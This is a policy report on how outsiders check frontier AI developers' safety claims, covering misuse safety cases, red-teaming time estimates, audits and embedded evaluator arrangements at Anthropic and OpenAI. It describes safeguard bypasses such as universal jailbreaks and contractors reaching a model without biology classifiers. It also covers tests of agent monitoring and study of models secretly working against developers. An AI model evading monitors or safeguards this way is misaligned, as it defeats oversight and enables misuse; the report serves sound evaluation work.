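The June events also cast doubt on how voluntary the terms are. A developer that knows the Commerce Department can cut off its customers overnight isn't entirely free to refuse a White House request. Ropes & Gray had predicted that companies might come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary terms. In that case, developers have some of the burdens of regulation without the published criteria a law would normally provide.

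### One agency as author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it. If the benchmark overlooks an important kind of attack, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, and the government would not ask for early access to it. Outsiders could not catch the mistake because both the test and the result are secret.

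Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the benchmark, and the NSA director has to consult several officials before deciding, so other agencies have some chance to object. But they are all part of the same administration, and few of them know as much about hacking as the NSA does.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable.

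The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to embarrass an important client. They could still catch technical errors, which is a large part of what the Federation wants. But a more accurate benchmark would not give the government any new power over a developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model.

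The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would be easier to introduce, because NIST could describe eligible work, such as running a power network or maintaining widely used software, without naming any partner. A hospital without access could then check whether it met the criteria and, if so, ask for an explanation.

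## How outside reviewers check a developer's safety claims

A government tester can report what a model did in a test, but no single test can confirm the broader claims developers usually make, such as that the risk of their model helping someone build a biological weapon is low. That risk also depends on who would try, how well the safeguards hold and how quickly the company notices when they fail.

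### The parts of a misuse claim

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways a developer can defend a safety claim. The developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, in which case a reviewer mainly needs to check the capability tests. If the model has the ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable, which takes much more evidence.

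Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer. Their top claim is that an AI assistant with its safeguards in place does not add more than a set amount of expected harm. Outsiders can check some parts of that claim much better than others:

| Part of the claim | What the developer has to show | What an outsider can do |
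|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Who would try, and how long they would persist | Judge the reasoning, since the numbers are expert estimates |
| What the model adds | How much an unprotected model raises their chance of success | Rerun the tests on a helpful-only version |
| Safeguard failures | How long it takes to get around the safeguards | Repeat the red-teaming, given enough access |
| Detection and repair | How soon the company notices a failure and fixes it | Inspect the company's records, or trust its word |
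| Remaining risk | That the added harm stays below the limit | Redo the calculation, but not confirm every input |

The attackers in this example are novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on the attempt. Even if the risk from these attackers is low, the risk from a state weapons programme might not be, so the developer needs a separate argument that the model poses no comparable risk when others use it.

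A reviewer can find some gaps in a developer's safety claims just by reading them. Anthropic, for example, has assumed that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on the majority of questions in a field. This assumption makes sense for a beginner, but an expert stuck on one step may need only one good answer, in which case a jailbreak that works once would be more dangerous than Anthropic's plan assumes.

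An outsider needs to know what the tests measured to check what the model adds. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could clearly interpret the results of only these evaluations, because they could usually see sample questions. Laboratory trials give better evidence of what people can do, but few reviewers could afford to repeat one.

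### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

Red-teamers often report only that they did or did not break a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues want to know how long it took, because an attacker may give up if the work takes too long. Their imaginary developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model) and records how much each person achieves over time.
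3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tested separately, such as account bans.
4. It combines the result with estimates of how long attackers would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

Real bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the developer leaves their accounts open and notifies them each time it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If a red-teamer works for 10 hours, triggers four bans and would need 5 hours to replace each account, the attack counts as 30 hours of work.

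Whether 30 hours is enough depends on the attackers. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack, that 90 of them give up after three months, and that 10 persist for a year. Suppose also that getting around the safeguards takes three months. With invented chances of success, the calculation could look like this:

| | Chance for each of the 90 | Chance for each of the 10 | Expected successful attacks a year |
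|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| AI without safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| AI with safeguards | 0 | 0.7% | 0.07 |

The unprotected model adds 0.18 successful attacks a year, and the protected one adds 0.06. The safeguards stop everyone who gives up early but only delay the others. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people on average, the protected model would still add 60 expected deaths a year.

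An outsider could redo this arithmetic in minutes and could repeat the red-teaming behind the three-month figure. But if 20 people rather than 10 persisted for a year, the added risk would double to 0.12, and red-teaming would not reveal the difference. Clymer and colleagues would get such figures by surveying experts. A police force or intelligence agency might know more, but nobody has a reliable count of people who would try to make a biological weapon if it were easier.

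Safeguards can also get weaker after release, as more people attack them. The imaginary developer therefore keeps red-teaming the model and fixes or restricts it before the estimated risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, which they call an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real company would need.

The delay makes a large difference. If the safeguards in the example failed completely for one month of the year and the risk were spread evenly over time, the added risk would rise from 0.06 to 0.07 attacks. An eleven-month failure would raise it to 0.17, nearly as high as it would be with no safeguards.

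A reviewer also has to consider how doubts about the parts of a safety claim add up. If someone is 90% confident in each of five parts, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 59%. Clymer and colleagues try to compensate by choosing cautious estimates, so that the overall claim may still be true if one part is somewhat wrong. For example, they use red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for.

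### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outsiders can test a model, review the developer's argument or audit the developer's practices. For example, if a developer uses a classifier to block questions about pathogens, a tester tries to get a forbidden question past it. A reviewer judges whether the test results justify the developer's conclusion about risk. An auditor checks whether the developer runs the classifier on all the traffic it says it does.

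*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's result.

At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because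 the top two levels are not yet feasible.

A company that hid its worst evidence well might thus pass an AAL-2 audit, just as an honest one could. The lead author works for AVERI, a non-profit that promotes third-party auditing, and some co-authors work for METR, which carries out outside assessments. They may therefore be inclined to favour audits, but they are frank about what audits cannot yet do.

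*Beyond Evaluations* also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw those findings when the conditions change. For example, if a company retrains its classifier, earlier results may no longer apply.

### What an audit of Anthropic could have caught

Only an audit was likely to catch Anthropic's eleven-month lapse on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Testers using the public product would have found the biological classifiers running, and reviewers reading the February 2026 risk report would not have found the gap because Anthropic had not considered those platforms.

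Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the company's usual reviews could not detect the traffic. An auditor could have found the problem by listing everyone who could use the models and checking which classifiers covered them.

Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 did not. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

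That is more reassuring about the 62 than about the 378. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, about 35 of the 378 could have been harmful without the sample being unusually lucky. The unread transcripts matter because Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Such a person's conversations would have looked like red-teaming. An outside reviewer with access could read the remaining 348 and determine whether any were harmful, though this would cover only the transcripts that Claude flagged.

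Detection was also the weak point in a second case. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, then contained it within 90 minutes, so a company that reported only its repair time would look much safer than it was.

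Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist. This is the right inference, and it applies to other developers too, since few outsiders have looked for such problems.

Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the trust had not used this power for the August report, and he thought it should do so next time.

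Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review part of the August draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model took 24 minutes and criticised, among other things, the complete removal of one informative incident from the public version. Anthropic published the criticism. Few human reviewers have had such broad access, but a company's own model is not independent, so an outsider would have to check its work.

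### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A developer cannot ban the users of a downloaded model or fix their copies, so OpenAI's safety claim depended almost entirely on what attackers could get the model to do after further training.

OpenAI imitated an attacker by training one of its models on harmful material and removing its refusals. It then tested whether the modified model reached the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined the method before OpenAI released the model.

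OpenAI showed METR an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from the same experiment on an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

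METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. One urgent recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version and added instructions with deliberate errors to the harmful training data.

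OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight as implemented, and METR considered a ninth partly addressed. OpenAI accepted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests.

OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation that mattered most for judging its claim. METR wanted to know what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI first described a holistic process, then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore help improve the tests but could not check whether the results supported OpenAI's rating. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish thresholds that rivals or attackers could exploit, but those are weak reasons for withholding them from a reviewer bound by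 a nondisclosure agreement.

OpenAI also limited the review to attackers with modest resources. METR points out that a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. OpenAI had excluded this case from the review.

METR's review had a practical effect because it took place before the release, when OpenAI could still change its experiments. METR did not publish its account until 23 October, 79 days after the release.

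### SecureBio and the biological chapters

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has two chapters on chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review them and says it lacks the expertise in such weapons to judge a related claim. A developer needs a specialist for this work, and SecureBio has carried out a pilot review of the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report. A review like this comes closer to properly checking a misuse claim than another set of test scores would. A specialist that can see the data behind a risk rating and question the company about it can form its own view of the risk without repeating every experiment.

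Outside reviewers should ask about the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic has published a contents list that includes evidence about how easily attackers can find highly effective universal jailbreaks and how the company fixes them. A specialist could compare that evidence with the company's records of bans and fixes, including cases it did not publish.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that outside reviewers' access varies between companies, that the companies often decide what outsiders test, and that they are not required to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of every model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some liability if they submit to testing and fix what it reveals. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models. SecureBio has an interest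 in the proposal because it supplies this kind of expertise, but its description of current practice matches METR's experience with gpt-oss.

Outside reviewers have mostly examined misuse safeguards without judging whether they are sufficient. UK AISI and CAISI reported weaknesses in 2025, SecureBio measured how often GPT-6 Astra refused requests, and CAISI, according to Anthropic, praised Fable 5's new safeguards. But even a strong safeguard can leave too much risk if the model is very dangerous. To judge whether safeguards are sufficient, a reviewer has to combine their failure rate with an estimate of who will attack them and what those attackers would gain.

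In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and products. Access has since improved in some cases. But most of the risk reviews and investigations that METR has listed since October 2025 concern what models do by themselves, such as sabotage or hacking, so they don't resolve the question about misuse.

### METR's review of automated research

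The most detailed public review of a developer's argument examines Anthropic's February 2026 report. In that report, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The claim is not about misuse, but the review shows how an outsider can check each step of an argument.

Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a basic fault in the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely",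 and Anthropic would have had unanimous support for a claim that none of them believed. A survey of 1,000 people would have had the same fault.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and afterwards wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation. It had no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

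METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but a model could speed up research dangerously while people still set the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields without fully arguing that AI research would be affected first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence.

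METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. By then METR had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A developer's claim about misuse risk can also be correct but poorly supported, and the developer may be wrong about its next model if it relies on the same kind of evidence.

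METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version drops one significant criticism, about the employee who had not answered, and a minor criticism, but keeps the verdict that the evidence was inadequate. METR (2026) had done the same for its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, because Anthropic was revising that report too.

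Readers can compare the two versions to see what the developer changed in response to criticism. But the improved wording does not make the survey more informative. METR recommended doing that with a larger sample, neutral questions and an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic could apply the same advice in biology, where its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 also relied on small groups of experts.

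METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. In April, Anthropic announced the much more capable Mythos Preview, and METR states that the review's conclusions do not apply to that model. Nine weeks is reasonable for careful work, but developers now release models so often that a review may describe a model that is no longer the most dangerous. Reviewers could save time by checking the parts of the argument that stay the same between models, such as the survey method, before the next model is ready.

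### Checking claims about rare catastrophes

Nobody can check a claim about the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack against long experience of similar cases, as engineers can with a bridge, and an absence of attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a developer claims that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, but the true chance could be 1 in 20. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% if the developer is right and 95% if the higher figure is right. Even ten such years in a row would have about a 60% chance of occurring under the higher risk.

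Reviewers would learn much faster by comparing a developer's predictions about frequent events with the results than by waiting to see whether an attack occurs. For example, before red-teaming starts, a developer can write down that it expects a universal jailbreak to take an expert 40 hours and that it expects to notice a stolen account within a day. If the jailbreak takes six hours and the theft goes unnoticed for three weeks, reviewers have good reason to doubt the developer's overall estimate of risk.

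The developer would still have to give reviewers records of its failures as well as its successes. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up interviews, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare gpt-oss's results with the company's thresholds, which were undisclosed. If reviewers choose at random which records to inspect, the company has less opportunity to select favourable ones. This works only if the records are complete, and the logs of Anthropic's contractor traffic were incomplete for eleven months.

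## Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewers

A reviewer depends on the developer for records, and often for the job itself. Five questions help show how independent the reviewer is:

1. Who selects the reviewer?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who decides what the reviewer examines?
4. Who can block or cut what the reviewer publishes?
5. Whom can the reviewer alert to a serious danger?

A developer that selects its own reviewer can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 20% chance of accepting a doubtful safety claim. A developer that picks one at random has a 20% chance of approval. If it can tell beforehand who would accept the claim, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

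AI companies can influence a reviewer without paying it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and tokens (the units of text that models process), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

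Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. No company could then withhold a reviewer's fee after an unfavorable report. But the Forum depends on the same companies, so someone else would have to decide which reviewers get the money.

### The seven choices in an embedded assessment

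Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven choices that the evaluators and the developer should settle before they start. Jacob Charnock also led the earlier paper that defined access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any area of the developer's work | At least the monitoring of the company's own AI agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
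| How to gather information | Computer systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible period, permanently | Permanently |
| When to assess | By invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, in advance |
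| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

Evaluators need several sources because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a document may describe a procedure that engineers no longer follow, and an evaluator who can both interview the engineers and test the system has a good chance of noticing.

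Fixed-length visits are easy to plan, but the evaluators may have to leave before they have answered every question, and their findings go out of date when the company changes its systems. Permanent evaluators can check whether repairs last, but they may grow too close to the people they assess. One remedy is to have colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings.

A developer that knows the date of a visit can tidy its documents and coach its staff. If it also decides whether the visit happens, it may invite evaluators only when it expects good results. Food and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits, but an AI company may need time to vet evaluators and prepare secure laptops for them.

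Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the final word on their reports and developers to be able to remove only sensitive information. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication. More developers might agree to a review with such a clause, but the public might learn only that the review had taken place.

An evaluator working in the office may also overhear secrets unrelated to the review. Besides the usual security measures, companies can require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. If the wait is long enough, an evaluator could be less likely than an employee to take secrets to a rival, since the employee may be free to move immediately.

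### The first assessments inside companies

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher played the role of a misbehaving model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The assessment did not test safeguards against misuse by people.

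An Anthropic employee proposed the project, and Anthropic and METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up. Anthropic fixed one problem within a day, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for when the company refuses to act.

The second engagement followed the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, but needed six days over three visits. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

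The Indian Express reports that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their findings on less complete evidence. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their conclusions. But they said that when they edited and redacted the report, they considered the risk that a harsh result might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident.

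The two organisations also tested OpenAI's agent monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, on stricter terms. Each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers cannot tell whether the summary is complete.

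METR used a different process for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI's own agents. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before the planned publication date.

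This gave METR more editorial freedom than in earlier projects, but a company could withdraw without the public knowing. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen only a report on the other four. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR let companies withdraw this way partly to maintain good relationships with them. METR was also slow to challenge redactions, and it mentioned them only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

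### The current terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

CNA reports that Anthropic announced three tiers of outside reviewer on 15 October 2026. Reviewers in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly dispute the redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

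A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. The table applies the five tests to three of the companies' arrangements:

| Test | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | Donors | Unclear | Unclear |
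| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices, but not customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Anthropic must approve | OpenAI can redact, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Alerts | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, and the public with its approval | OpenAI and the public |

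METR has the strongest position of the three. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has promised to describe its access and its limits openly (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

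SecureBio has much weaker rights. Anthropic says it requires its approval for new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. This explanation fits SecureBio less well, because it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

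Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, trade secrecy or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones.

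Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it in a published report only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that the company skipped a test, for example, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo cannot publish it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

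OpenAI's other three assessors have different tasks:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

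Goodfire is the least independent of the four in this role. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is a sign of independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to criticize a possible buyer.

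### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have narrow assignments, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

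OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

The objection is fair if we judge the programme by Altman's promise, because an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge, though he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and started at all. A narrow assignment can still produce useful evidence about the claim it covers, but it is much less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to include.

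Embedded evaluators also need employees who feel safe telling them about problems. OpenAI fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Boise State Public Radio's report does not include OpenAI's reasons for the firings, so it does not establish that the company punished anyone for helping outsiders. The firings may still make employees more cautious, whatever the reasons, and a list of approved contacts gives them little protection.

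### Why misuse gets less of this scrutiny

Almost all the embedded work so far examines how the developers' own agents and models behave. Charnock and colleagues focus on this too, because they consider the risks urgent and hard to assess from outside. SecureBio, the reviewer at Anthropic with a weapons assignment, is in the lowest tier, so misuse gets less attention from people with broad access.

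METR's place in the top tier does not fill this gap, because METR lacks expertise in biological weapons and the ban on seeing customer data would probably prevent it from reading the conversations in which misuse happens. Anthropic has a good reason for the ban, since customers expect privacy. As a compromise, a specialist could choose flagged conversations at random and read them after Anthropic removes names and other identifying details.

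Charnock and colleagues point out that testing dangerous biological abilities on site could also be safer than remote testing, and they list the protection of model weights as a possible subject for embedded evaluators. A specialist with METR's level of access could also look for gaps in misuse safeguards, such as Anthropic's eleven-month lapse.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the people said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October, a week before the company announced METR's terms.

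The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous reviewers controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot establish what each side asked for. But Reuters did see a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

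Evaluators had already set out minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Developers can grant most of this without revealing trade secrets, since a report can describe the size and subject of a redaction without disclosing its content.

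To keep secrets from reaching competitors, the companies have discussed assigning employees to watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. An observer would make it harder for employees to speak freely. The ban would be less of a burden if it applied only to individual evaluators, because METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The strongest example of secrecy is a METR review that Anthropic says is separate from its embedded programme. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

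Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A similar argument would apply to a review of biological safeguards, because the best evidence might be a jailbreak that still works.

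McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from everyone outside the company. A government body could read a nearly complete version in secure conditions. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar for serious or unresolved concerns, with the recipient and the conditions agreed in advance. They recommend escalating concerns to a government only as an extension of their basic plan, because developers may refuse to join a voluntary scheme that includes it.

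### Promises, audit laws and bank examiners

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

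The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its November assessments. But it is so vague that a company can choose a friendly reviewer, define a narrow task and still claim to have kept its promise. In October, about 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents.

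Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The audits start in 2028. A developer can't cancel an audit because it expects bad results, but it still hires the auditor. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer with a weak safety framework might pass if the framework met the legal requirements.

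California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers can do these assessments themselves. California legislators have also considered a public registry of AI auditors. A registry could help exclude unqualified firms, but a developer choosing from a long list could still pick the most lenient auditor.

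In June 2026 the EU's AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have under the Code of Practice (European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)). Strict criteria could rule out a reviewer that the developer might buy or hire for other work. They could also leave very few candidates, as a ban on past ties would at CAISI.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. METR's access resembles the examiners' more closely than its authority does. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps staff at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. The regulator, not the bank, selects the examiners and decides what they inspect. Fees from banks fund most of its work, but a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes a finding. Senior examiners must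 wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

METR's reviews are more public than US bank examination reports, which are confidential. But a bank examiner who finds a serious problem works for an agency that can order the bank to fix it, while METR can only tell Anthropic and, within the limits of the redactions, the public. An auditor under the Illinois law is also less independent than a bank examiner, because the company being audited hires the auditor.

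Government control over who reviews a model is also risky. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving UK AISI early access to models for safety tests. A law could reduce interference from both developers and governments by letting a regulator assign one reviewer and leaving the developer free to invite others.
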